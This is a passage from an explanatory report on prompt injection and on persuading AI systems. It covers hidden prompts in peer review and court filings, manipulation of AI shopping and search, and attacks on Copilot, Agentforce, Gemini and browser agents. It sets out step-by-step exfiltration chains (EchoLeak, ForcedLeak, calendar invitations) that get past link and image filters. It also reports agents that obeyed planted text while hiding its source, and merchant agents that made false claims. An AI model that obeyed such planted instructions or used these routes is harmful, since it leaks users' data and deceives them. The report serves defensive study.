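Three open models in the same test, DeepSeek-R1 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, hardly reacted to either kind of text. They also gave ratings that do not exist on ICLR's form in 56 to 70 per cent of their reviews. Keuper suggests that they were hardly affected because they are poor at following any detailed instructions, which also makes them less useful to a reviewer who wants to copy the output into a form.

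The benchmark by Li and colleagues is the best evidence on newer models, and it shows a wide gap between developers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely raised a low-scored paper to 8, but Gemini 3 Flash often did. The paper's text gives Gemini's rate as 70.9 per cent, but its table gives between 63 and 69 per cent for each of the three conferences, so about two-thirds is a safer figure. The rates also vary with the papers: with the same instruction and rating scale, GPT-4o-mini promoted 92 per cent of its lower-scored papers from ICLR 2023 but only 26 per cent from ICLR 2025. Each model's rate also covers a different set of papers, because it counts only those the model had scored low, and a model that tends to give high scores has few of them.

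The 78 and 86 per cent reported by Torrielli and colleagues are the shares of hidden instructions that the chatbots followed. Some of these were instructions that an organiser might plant to detect AI use. A chatbot that inserts a requested phrase counts as following an instruction even if its verdict on the paper does not change, so these rates cannot be compared with a rise in ratings.

Hidden text can influence a model only if the model reads it. Keuper uploaded PDFs containing white or tiny text and asked the chatbots about it. ChatGPT had read the text, but Gemini had not, apparently because Google's service worked from an image of the page. The high rate that Torrielli and colleagues later found for Gemini suggests that this protection did not last or did not cover the way they hid their text. The most effective position for hidden text also varies by model. Torrielli and colleagues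 found text near the beginning most effective overall, but Gemini 3 Flash was most vulnerable to text at the end.

### How ICML caught reviewers with the same trick

Conference organisers can trap reviewers using the same mechanism as an author's hidden prompt, and ICML 2026 did this to its own reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), a post by the programme chairs, explains that the conference had two policies. Policy A banned reviewers from using language models, while Policy B allowed them to use models to understand a paper and polish a review. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

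The organisers then hid an instruction in every submitted PDF for any model reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the file and pasted the model's answer into the review form would usually paste the phrases too.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to avoid false accusations. Ordinary AI detectors look for features of style, so a person who happens to write like a chatbot may be accused repeatedly. Rao and colleagues instead choose the marker at random, so the chance of a coincidental match depends on the number of possible markers, not on how people write.

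The number of possible markers must be large because a conference checks so many reviews. One marker was an opening phrase built from five slots with 2, 5, 5, 4 and 6 options, which makes 1,200 combinations. An honest reviewer would have at most a 1 in 1,200 chance of matching the chosen phrase, but across 10,000 honest reviews that could mean about eight false matches. A fake citation that combines one of 9,999 common surnames with one of 11 years allows 109,989 combinations, which reduces the expected number of false matches to about 0.1.

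ICML went further and drew two phrases for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. The probability of drawing any given pair is below one in ten billion. False matches are likelier than that because a long review may contain several dictionary phrases by chance, but the organisers still put the probability of wrongly flagging at least one Policy A review at 0.0001. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was reporting it.

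The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed not to use a language model. ICML deleted those reviews. It removed 51 reviewers altogether because the check had flagged more than half of their reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, because the person designated to review in return for each paper had broken the rule. Those papers belonged to 398 of the 506 reviewers, and the other 108 had no such submission.

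About 1 per cent of all reviews were flagged, but only Policy A reviews could be flagged, so the rate among those must have been higher. The true number of violations was probably higher than the number flagged, because the trap was publicly known for almost the entire review period and anyone could avoid it by removing the hidden text or rewriting the answer. Agarwal and colleagues say it may have caught only the most careless cases.

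The trap works only if models follow instructions planted by a third party. ICML tested frontier models shortly before the submission deadline, and most of them did so more than 80 per cent of the time. In earlier tests by Rao and colleagues, models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inserted the fake citation in 98.6 per cent of reviews on average. That figure measures how often models followed a harmless request, not how often hidden instructions raised a score, though Lin cites it as evidence of how well hidden instructions work.

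Compared with GPT-5.4's 1.8 per cent, these rates suggest that a model can learn to refuse a familiar request for praise and still follow an innocuous instruction from the same source. The tests used different models, so they don't prove this. If developers teach models to ignore all instructions in documents, authors will no longer be able to use such instructions to cheat, but organisers will also be unable to use them to catch reviewers who rely on models.

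### Objections to the trap

ICML's organisers passed the method to NeurIPS, which used hidden prompts in 2026 to enforce a ban on uploading papers to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that reviewers complained. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that setting such a trap presumes bad faith and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, argued that it blames reviewers for deeper problems in peer review.

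Auer also described mistaking the hidden text for an attempt by the authors to cheat. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, and this made some of the text visible in one paper, which he at first rejected. He withdrew the accusation only after finding similar text in a second paper and reading about it on Reddit. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. The NeurIPS committee replied that it was telling reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers, but this helps only reviewers who ask about them.

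Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' copy of her own. The phrases The Transmitter quotes are ordinary enough for a person to write unaided. If NeurIPS used the same phrases widely, a match would be much weaker evidence than a match with one of ICML's random pairs. The committee declined to discuss the details because that would make the prompts less effective.

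Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair and one of the method's inventors, says that it is feasible and that researchers gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted AI reviews. ICML's version is easier to defend than the honeypots in the 18 preprints, because its phrases help no author and the rule applied only to reviewers who had accepted it. The penalty was less well targeted, because rejecting a reviewer's paper also hurts its other authors, who may have done nothing wrong.

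### A filing addressed to the court's AI

The honeypot defence reappeared in a Connecticut lawsuit that Matthew Elliott, representing himself, brought against the New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes instructions in white, 3-point type throughout one of his filings, telling any AI model that read it to side with him. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. noticed unusual white space while reading the papers in print. It describes his ruling of 6 August 2026 as apparently the first in the United States to punish an injection aimed at a court.

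Elliott said he was auditing the court's AI. Some of his motions had come back with only the word "denied", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading them. This explanation has the same weakness as the authors' honeypots, because the hidden text asked for a result in his favour. It also doesn't explain why he hid text again after the judge had specifically warned against it, and once more on the morning of the hearing (Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*). He told the court that the later messages were a joke, but Spader did not believe him.

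The court does not use AI to review filings, so Spader wrote that the planted text had not affected any ruling. He nevertheless held that "the wrong lies in the attempt". He reasoned that a filing is addressed to both the court and the other side, who must be able to see it to answer it. Text that only a machine can read resembles an *ex parte* communication, in which one party speaks to the judge without the other's knowledge. Elliott could have raised his concerns about AI in visible words, and the judge treated his decision to hide them as evidence of bad intent.

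The judge was also not the only intended victim. A clerk or the opposing lawyers might have run the filing through their own model without the court knowing. A rule that punished only successful injections would therefore be hard to apply, because someone would have to show what each reader's software had done with the text, and the victim of a successful attack would have no reason to check.

Connecticut already had a court rule requiring people to verify a model's output before they file it. The rule was written with invented case citations in mind and does not cover text designed to corrupt somebody else's model. Spader relied instead on the duty of candour and the court's inherent power to protect its own proceedings. In support, he cited a Brazilian decision on prompt injection, which he had used Google's Gemini to translate. He also uses AI tools to check legal authorities, and he welcomed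 honest use of AI by people who cannot afford a lawyer.

As a penalty, he withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically. Elliott can continue the case on paper. The sanction is mild, but it also prevents Elliott from hiding instructions in white text, which doesn't show up when printed on white paper.

### What was reading, and what was checking

In other legal examples, the effect of planted text depended on who or what read and checked the documents. In Connecticut, the attempt failed because the judge read and checked the filing, and the court used no model to review filings. In Parauapebas, Brazil, in May 2026, a software system called Galileu flagged the planted text, and the court fined the lawyers. In December 2025, researchers tested planted text on Vincent, a legal research assistant made by vLex. The text took effect because Vincent read it and no check stopped it.

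Spader made his discovery only because he read a paper copy and wondered about a gap. A court that receives thousands of electronic filings cannot count on that, so software such as Galileu is the more realistic check. Published rulings also give a skewed picture of the danger, because courts can punish only the attempts that somebody notices. We know the attack in the Vincent test worked because the people who planted the text reported it.

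Unlike most readers of untrusted content, courts and conferences know who submitted the document. They can fine a lawyer, reject a paper or restrict a litigant, which may deter professionals with a reputation to lose. But Elliott continued after a direct warning, and hundreds of ICML reviewers were caught by a trap they could have read about. Deterrence also requires a reasonable chance of detection, and Collu and colleagues easily disguised their text from a simple search.

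## Can sellers, advertisers and posters sway the models that rank or moderate them?

Search engines and online shops, unlike courts and conferences, take in text from millions of strangers, many of whom earn money if it ranks well. Models now read this text to select sources for an answer, pick a product or approve an advertisement. According to *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 30 to 45 per cent of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and about 23 per cent made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025.

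### How a seller's page gets into an AI answer

AI search tools commonly work in three steps, which *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced for an experiment. A retriever scores every document in an index against the user's question and keeps the closest matches. A reranker, often a language model itself, compares those documents more carefully and ranks them. The generator, the model that writes the answer, receives only the top few. A seller controls none of these components, but it controls the text of its own page, which all three process.

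A generated answer cites only a few documents, so being cited is valuable. Marketers call trying to get cited *generative engine optimisation*, or GEO. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to a 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, which found that adding citations and statistics to a page made it substantially more visible in generated answers.

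Earlier experiments on hostile GEO assumed that the altered page would reach the generator, and the strongest attacks succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. Yin and colleagues tested seven attacks on Amazon product data without that assumption. Only the reranker's top five products reached the generator, and the attacks altered products originally ranked tenth. An attack counted as successful if the generator included the altered product in its three recommendations.

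| Planted text | Success if retrieval is guaranteed | Success through the whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| A standard command to favour the product | 44% | 15% |
| A model-written argument for the product | 50% | 54% |
| A model-written review of the product | 55% | 47% |
| Text refined by a branching search | 57% | 40% |
| Machine-optimised strings (three methods) | 1–2% | 1–2% |

The standard command did badly because it added words unrelated to the shopper's query, and the retriever dropped about 40 per cent of the pages that contained it. The model-written arguments often repeated the query, which moved their pages up the ranking. Retrieval can therefore block attacks that add irrelevant text, but it can also help those that resemble relevant product copy.

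Yin and colleagues conclude that the threat is narrower than earlier work suggested. This holds for stock commands and optimised strings, but the best attack got a product recommended about half the time when it would otherwise never have reached the generator. These rates are not estimates for commercial search tools, because the experiment used one small model, Qwen3-8B, which the team knew was highly vulnerable, and left out customer ratings and sales history, which are harder for a seller to fake.

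### One comment on a busy page

Sellers can also put text on pages they do not own. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines agents that run many searches and combine the results into a long report. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, three open systems took 17 to 23 per cent of their pages from sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The same few pages recurred across questions, and one system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set of product comparisons. An attacker can therefore find a page that recurs and add a comment to it without having to guess what a user will ask.

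The researchers simulated this by altering search results on their way to the agent, without changing the live web. In the smallest version, they added 13 words to the snippet of one search result. The altered text reached the agent in 57 to 76 per cent of runs. When it did, 38 to 51 per cent of the reports mentioned whatever the attacker was promoting. This second range covers only runs in which the agent received the text, according to the paper's introduction, although the abstract presents it as a share of all reports. Multiplying the two ranges gives an overall success rate of very roughly 22 to 39 per cent.

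In one example, an agent recommended a fictitious Mexican restaurant in Austin alongside real ones and cited a Reddit thread as its source. The planted text, a form of data injection, looked like an ordinary recommendation. The technique also worked in full Reddit threads, where the planted text made up no more than 4 per cent of the total.

The researchers declined to test the commercial products of OpenAI and Google because that would have meant planting false text on the live web. They found that 12.1 per cent of the citations in Gemini Deep Research led to user-written pages, so it is exposed to the same kind of comment. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, Thomas Germain describes a similar test on live products, in which he got ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews to repeat an invented claim. Few people write about journalists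 who eat hot dogs, so this was probably easier than promoting a product in a crowded market.

After an early version of the paper became public, several online communities told Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov that people were already posting text meant to sway AI answers, and a forum on medical supplements changed its moderation practices. The team then simulated the attack on 460 questions about high-risk supplements. Altering a single page led agents to recommend a fake compound 10 per cent of the time. Excluding user-written pages stops the attack but makes the reports worse, because those pages often contain the experience users want.

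### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Text on a web page affects an answer only when the search tool finds it. Some companies have tried to gain a more lasting advantage through the memory that assistants keep between conversations. *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), a post by Microsoft's security researchers, describes the method. A website's "Summarize with AI" button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

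Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies. All were real businesses, including one security vendor, and they worked in more than a dozen industries, such as health, finance and law. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, among them a code package called CiteMET, that made such a button easy to add to a site.

This is good evidence that companies try the technique but weak evidence that it works. Microsoft counted distinct prompts, not clicks or altered memories. It reports that the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The count covers only links that appeared in email, so it doesn't measure how many websites have these buttons.

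The technique doesn't require a model to obey a web page, because the link enters the instruction as the user's own message. A model that ignored every command in retrieved content would still have reason to follow this one. Protection has to come partly from the software around the model, which could show the user the whole request before sending it or ask permission before saving anything to memory.

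### What makes a shopping agent choose a product?

A shopping agent chooses one product and may then buy it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They created 500 random arrangements for each of eight product categories, varying position, labels, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Three models then chose a product for a typical shopper. For a product that a model would normally choose 10 per cent of the time, the table shows the estimated chance of it being chosen after one change.

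| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position also affected the models' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

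The shop controls position and labels, but sellers write their own descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, and told it not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but the most successful one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. A real seller could try many rewrites and keep whichever one worked.

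In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured in money how strongly a claim about a product influences a model's choice, which the model's rate of choosing the product doesn't show. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The audit covered 113,472 trials on seven models. The results below are for headphones.

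| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral fact | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only a few are left in stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| It is the top seller, with over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (the rival's listing: one in ten returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

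Six kinds of sentence each won at least 95 per cent of GPT-4o's choices when prices were equal, but their price premiums ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. The strongest was worth about 28 dollars to the seller on a 130-dollar pair of headphones. GPT-4o was sensitive to relevance. A recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9 per cent on a coffee machine, compared with 21.6 per cent for one that suited the product. However, GPT-4o had no way to check whether either recommendation was real.

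The two studies seem to disagree about how much a product's position matters. Buecheler and colleagues found that being listed first was worth at most 3.2 per cent of the price for price-sensitive models. Allouah and colleagues estimated that, for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving from the bottom row to the top was worth roughly a doubling of the price. The studies' designs probably explain much of this difference. When two products are otherwise identical, even a small price difference is a good reason to choose the cheaper one, but on a page of eight different products, price is one of several considerations. If that is the reason, the two-product test may also understate the value of a bestseller claim in a real shop.

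Repeating persuasive text at several points can have a larger effect. In *AgentLAB* (2026), researchers planted sales arguments in search results and product pages, and agents that had chosen products priced near the cheapest suitable option switched to ones two to three times as expensive. In one run, the agent saw an option for $13.71 and chose one for $49.99.

Most of these models are no longer current, but newer small ones still respond to sales language. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini by having them choose one software tool, such as a weather service, from a set of listings. The models gave a checkable claim no more weight than empty praise. When a listing stated a numerical limit in prose, adding praise beside it made the models more likely to choose tools that could not do the job. Larger models may do better, but developers often use small ones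 for routine tasks because they cost less.

Users can also give reviewers influence over a purchase without meaning to. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, includes tasks in which the user authorises a substitute if the reviews recommend one. The request is reasonable, but it lets a fake review change what the agent buys.

### An advertisement addressed to its reviewer

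Platforms also use models to block text, and its writers have a strong incentive to get it through. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained hidden text aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements. The text posed as new system instructions, claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement, and repeated that the advertisement was approved.

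The evidence in this case supports only an attempt to bypass AI ad review, although a heading in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) calls it the first real-world "bypass". The same section acknowledges that Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed ad checker. Unit 42's account also does not identify an advertising platform whose model read the page. Even if a platform had accepted the ad, that would not prove the hidden text was responsible, because a reviewer can miss an ordinary scam.

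A model that reviews text can fail by obeying planted text or by not recognising it. Yin and colleagues tested for the second failure in three ready-made classifiers that screen text for other models. Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly all the standard commands but almost none of the model-written reviews and arguments, which were the most successful attacks. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard missed most attacks of most kinds, and when one document in ten was an attack, their false alarms usually outnumbered their correct ones. General-purpose detectors had similar trouble with hidden skills lists in résumés.

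A version of Prompt Guard that the team retrained on attacks from 104 queries caught almost all the attacks in testing. The team takes this as a sign that these attacks are easy to detect, but the detector had trained on the same seven attack methods, and nobody revised the attacks to evade it. False alarms would also be a problem. When one document in ten was an attack, about three in ten alarms were false. If only one document in 100 were an attack, the same error rates would make roughly three-quarters or more of the alarms false, and a platform that acted on them would reject many honest sellers.

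Planted text can also make a filter too strict. Unit 42 lists pages with text meant to trigger an assistant's safety filters so that it refuses to process them. A site owner might do this to keep AI tools away. A commenter could perhaps do the same to someone else's page.

### Where does persuasion become manipulation?

Sellers write to get their products chosen, and few people would object to a clear description of a good one. But researchers and companies disagree about when writing for a model becomes manipulation.

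Buecheler and colleagues distinguish acceptable from unacceptable wording by whether it is true. They assume that every sentence in their experiment is true of the product, and they accept that sellers might use their method to find the most effective wording. This standard rules out invented customers and experts, although a model that reads only the listing cannot tell that they are invented. It permits the statement that nine in ten buyers keep a product. GPT-4o accepted a price 22 per cent higher with that statement than with the equivalent statement that one in ten buyers returns it.

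It is harder to ensure that listings are true when sellers also delegate the writing to AI agents. *Toolflation* (2026) describes a market in which sellers' agents improved their listings for AI buyers without being told to. It also cites experiments by Yang and colleagues in which merchant agents told to beat a rival claimed features their products lacked, even when instructed to be honest. A business could therefore publish false claims that no person there decided to make.

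Li, Shao and colleagues argue instead that optimisation and manipulation "differ in intent rather than mechanism". The hostile pages in their experiments keep the facts of the originals and contain no instructions, so there is little for fact-checkers and injection filters to flag. Their defence trains a reranker to prefer the original version of a page to the optimised one, and gives the generator written guidance on which sources to rely on. The defence cut the average attack success rate from 50.32 to 6.20 per cent across seven rewriting methods and five models, while preserving 94.12 per cent of the answers' use of legitimate evidence.

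However, the defence discounts a style of writing that models tend to favour, and it cannot detect the writer's intent. A charity that added statistics and citations to its page to inform readers could produce much the same text as an attacker, and the reranker might demote both.

A third approach is to ask who the text was written for. *GEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for ranking manipulation, has a model judge whether text is meant to influence an AI ranking system "rather than to describe the item to a human reader". The Connecticut judge who imposed sanctions over hidden text in a court filing reasoned similarly. This test easily covers commands written in white text on a white background. It is less useful against one of the benchmark's own attack methods, which produces natural-sounding product copy that never addresses a model. The judging model must also look for exaggerated promotional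 claims that do not inform a buyer, which are also common in ordinary advertising.

Microsoft puts more weight on consent. It compares memory-writing buttons to adware because they keep promoting a brand without the user's clear awareness or agreement. By this standard, even a truthful recommendation is illegitimate if a company secretly plants it in a user's assistant through a summary button.

Google's spam policy for search covers techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems into featuring content prominently, and it now explicitly includes attempts to manipulate AI answers. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google made this clarification on 15 May 2026 without adding new rules. Google may take action against sites that break the policy, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply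 to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. But the policy doesn't cover other companies' assistants or shopping agents.

Hidden commands and fabricated claims fail most of these tests. The main dispute is over visible, truthful text tuned to a model's tendencies, and punishing sellers is unlikely to stop it. If a phrase is worth a fifth of the price, honest sellers will also find it by trial and error. A shop could reduce the phrase's value by giving agents verified sales figures and return rates in a standard format, so they rely less on each seller's wording. Sellers might welcome this. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work in which recommendation rates fell for every product as attacks on AI search spread.

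## What can an email, a form or a web page make an assistant do?

A seller whose page sways a shopping agent gains a sale, but an attacker whose text reaches a workplace assistant may gain much more, because the assistant can open its user's mail, files and calendar. Some assistants can also run programs, operate devices in the home or make payments. The attacker doesn't need any of this access, only a way to get text to a model that has it.

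### From an incoming email to stolen data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers an employee's questions by searching the mail and files that the employee may read and passing relevant passages to a model. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email from outside a company could make Copilot send some of this material to an attacker. The flaw became known as EchoLeak, and its number in the public register of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

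1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains no malware, and it reads like an ordinary business request to a human recipient. Microsoft used a classifier to catch commands aimed at Copilot, but this wording got past it.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents, so the model receives the attacker's text and the company's confidential material together.
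3. The model follows the planted instructions. It picks out sensitive details and writes them into a web address on the attacker's server, which it includes in its answer. It does not mention the email, because the instructions tell it not to.
4. Copilot's software normally removes links to outside sites from answers, but it recognises only the usual notation for a link. The planted instructions ask for a less common notation, and the address survives.
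5. A link would still need a click. The instructions therefore ask for an image, because the program that displays the answer fetches images automatically. Requesting an image from that address delivers the data written into it.
6. The display program blocks images from unapproved sites. However, one approved address belongs to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of other pages. The request goes to this service, which passes it on to the attacker.

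The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. An earlier attack on Copilot was easier to avoid because the victim had to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the email used, which made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in that link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

EchoLeak, which security researchers call a "zero-click" attack, still depended on the employee asking Copilot something. The attacker could not choose when the attack would happen or be sure that Copilot's search would retrieve the email. These limits give little protection to someone who uses Copilot every day, especially as an attacker could send many emails on different subjects.

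Microsoft began repairs by April 2025 and completed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Security published the attack on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips images and the less common link notation from incoming outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. The first change blocks this way of sending data out. The second keeps some untrusted content away from the model, but Copilot's answers may then omit useful emails. Neither change gives the model a reliable way to distinguish instructions from data.

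*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a related attack that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The attack needed no image because the agent could browse the web and send the request itself. The request left from OpenAI's servers and might never have appeared in the user's browser history or the employer's security logs. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

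An email can also get an agent to run code. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports a test by Salt Labs on Manus, a general-purpose agent connected to Gmail. Manus recognised an ordinary planted command and warned its owner. The researchers then put a harmless program into an email in an unusual encoding. Manus ran the program on a server while trying to decode it, and warned its owner only afterwards. Salt Labs says this route no longer works, but the test shows that a warning is useful only if the software checks content before acting on it.

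### Text typed into a public form

An email has to pass a spam filter, but anyone can submit text through a form on a company's website, and the company wants its staff to read it.

Companies use Salesforce to keep records of customers and of *leads*, people who might become customers. Its Web-to-Lead feature creates a new record from whatever a visitor types into a web form. AI agents built on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, can then answer employees' questions about those records. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma Security found an attack, ForcedLeak, that combined the two and affected any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead enabled. Noma reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and it received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

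The attacker typed instructions into the form's Description field, which is normally for a visitor's comments (Dataconomy, 2025). The instructions took effect only when an employee asked the agent about that lead. They then made the agent look up the email addresses of the company's leads and add an image whose web address contained them (Willison, 2025, *ForcedLeak*). As in EchoLeak, loading the image sent the data out.

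Salesforce's software allowed images only from trusted domains, but one of those domains had expired, so an attacker could have bought it. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September Salesforce had recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending data to addresses outside a trusted list.

Hackread also reports advice to check all existing leads for unusual submissions. Blocking outgoing requests does not remove planted text from a database. An instruction submitted months ago could still affect an agent that later gains another way to send data, such as permission to write emails. It could also change what the agent tells a salesperson about the lead, and that requires no outgoing request.

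### Calendar invitations that operate a home

An assistant can read a calendar invitation that the user hasn't accepted. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent invitations with planted text in the title to their own Google accounts. They tested three assistants built on Google's Gemini models: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the titles. Planted text could also reach the assistant through email subjects and the names of shared documents.

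Google had divided these assistants into parts, partly to limit such attacks. A central model plans the work and calls specialised agents for the calendar, the home and other services. The calendar agent cannot call the home agent, and neither can read the other's working context. But the calendar agent has to report event titles to the central model, which can call any agent. The planted text contained instructions for the central model to wait until the user said something like "thanks" and then use the home agent. In one demonstration, the user replied politely to a list of meetings, and the home agent then opened the apartment's windows.

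Nassi and colleagues sort their attacks into five classes according to what the planted text takes over.

| Class | What the planted text takes over | Results described |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The current conversation | Abuse read aloud, an unwanted investment tip, a phishing link |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Information saved for later conversations | Repeated false information |
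| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text | Calendar events deleted or added |
| Automatic agent invocation | A different Google agent | Windows opened, boiler or lights switched on |
| Automatic app invocation | Other apps on an Android phone | Live video through Zoom, approximate location, a file download, stolen meeting titles and email subjects |

The paper counts 14 attacks, but not all are new demonstrations. It relies on someone else's earlier demonstration for saving false information in Gemini's memory. It describes a "worm", an email that would spread itself to the victim's contacts, as something an attacker could build from the data theft.

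Nassi and colleagues report that 73 per cent of the threats are high to critical, but the paper's list puts ten of the 14 (71 per cent) in that range. Each rating combines the worst harm an attack could do with its likelihood. The likelihood score is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as equipment, skill and preparation time. Almost every attack scored 2.5 for likelihood because it needed only a laptop, moderate computing skills, the victim's email address and a routine question from the victim.

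That score measures how easy an attack is to mount, not how often Gemini follows the planted instructions or how often anyone tries the attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes in its analysis of the Zoom attack that asking about calendar events does not guarantee that the planted text will take effect. The 73 per cent figure also depends on which attacks the researchers chose to list, so it is not the probability of serious harm.

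The most likely attacker may be someone the victim knows. Google Calendar can keep invitations from unknown senders off a user's calendar, but this would not stop a colleague, a former friend or a jealous spouse. They may also have more reason than a stranger to want the victim's location or a view of the victim's home.

Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025, six months before they published the paper. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on its products. It said it had since added more confirmation prompts before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect planted instructions. It deployed these defences to all users before publication.

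The paper estimates that its proposed defences could reduce every threat to medium risk or below. These defences overlap only partly with Google's list, and the researchers did not test either set by attacking a system that used it. The estimate assumes that an attacker facing the proposed defences would need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation. Even so, the new likelihood score averages 1.17 across six factors, just under the 1.2 threshold for the next category. One more point on any factor would return the video and email theft attacks to high risk.

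### Browsers that read pages and act on them

A browser agent reads web pages, clicks and types for its user, often on sites where the user is already logged in. Any page it visits is an entry point for attackers, and a tool for reading the web can also send data out.

Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, demonstrated an attack on an agent that could fetch web pages and search a fictional company's internal documents. They asked it to summarise a blog post containing hidden white text with instructions to find a secret project code and then request a web address with the code in it. The agent used the same tool to read the post and to leak the secret. Web search completes Willison's lethal trifecta, even though a company might regard it as a harmless, read-only privilege.

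The attack worked in 72.4 per cent of attempts on Grok 4 and in none on GPT-5-nano. Rall and colleagues tried each disguised version of the instruction only once per model and added no defences beyond those in the models, so their result is better evidence about the attack route than about how a finished product would perform. Developers of browser agents also publish their own tests of models together with some of the surrounding protections.

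Web pages have made finished products leak data too. In June 2026, the security company LayerX described a technique called BioShocking, in which a web page persuades an agent that it is playing a game whose rules replace its usual ones. LayerX tested six AI browser tools, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). All six leaked sensitive data, and most of their makers had not fixed the problem by the end of June (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*).

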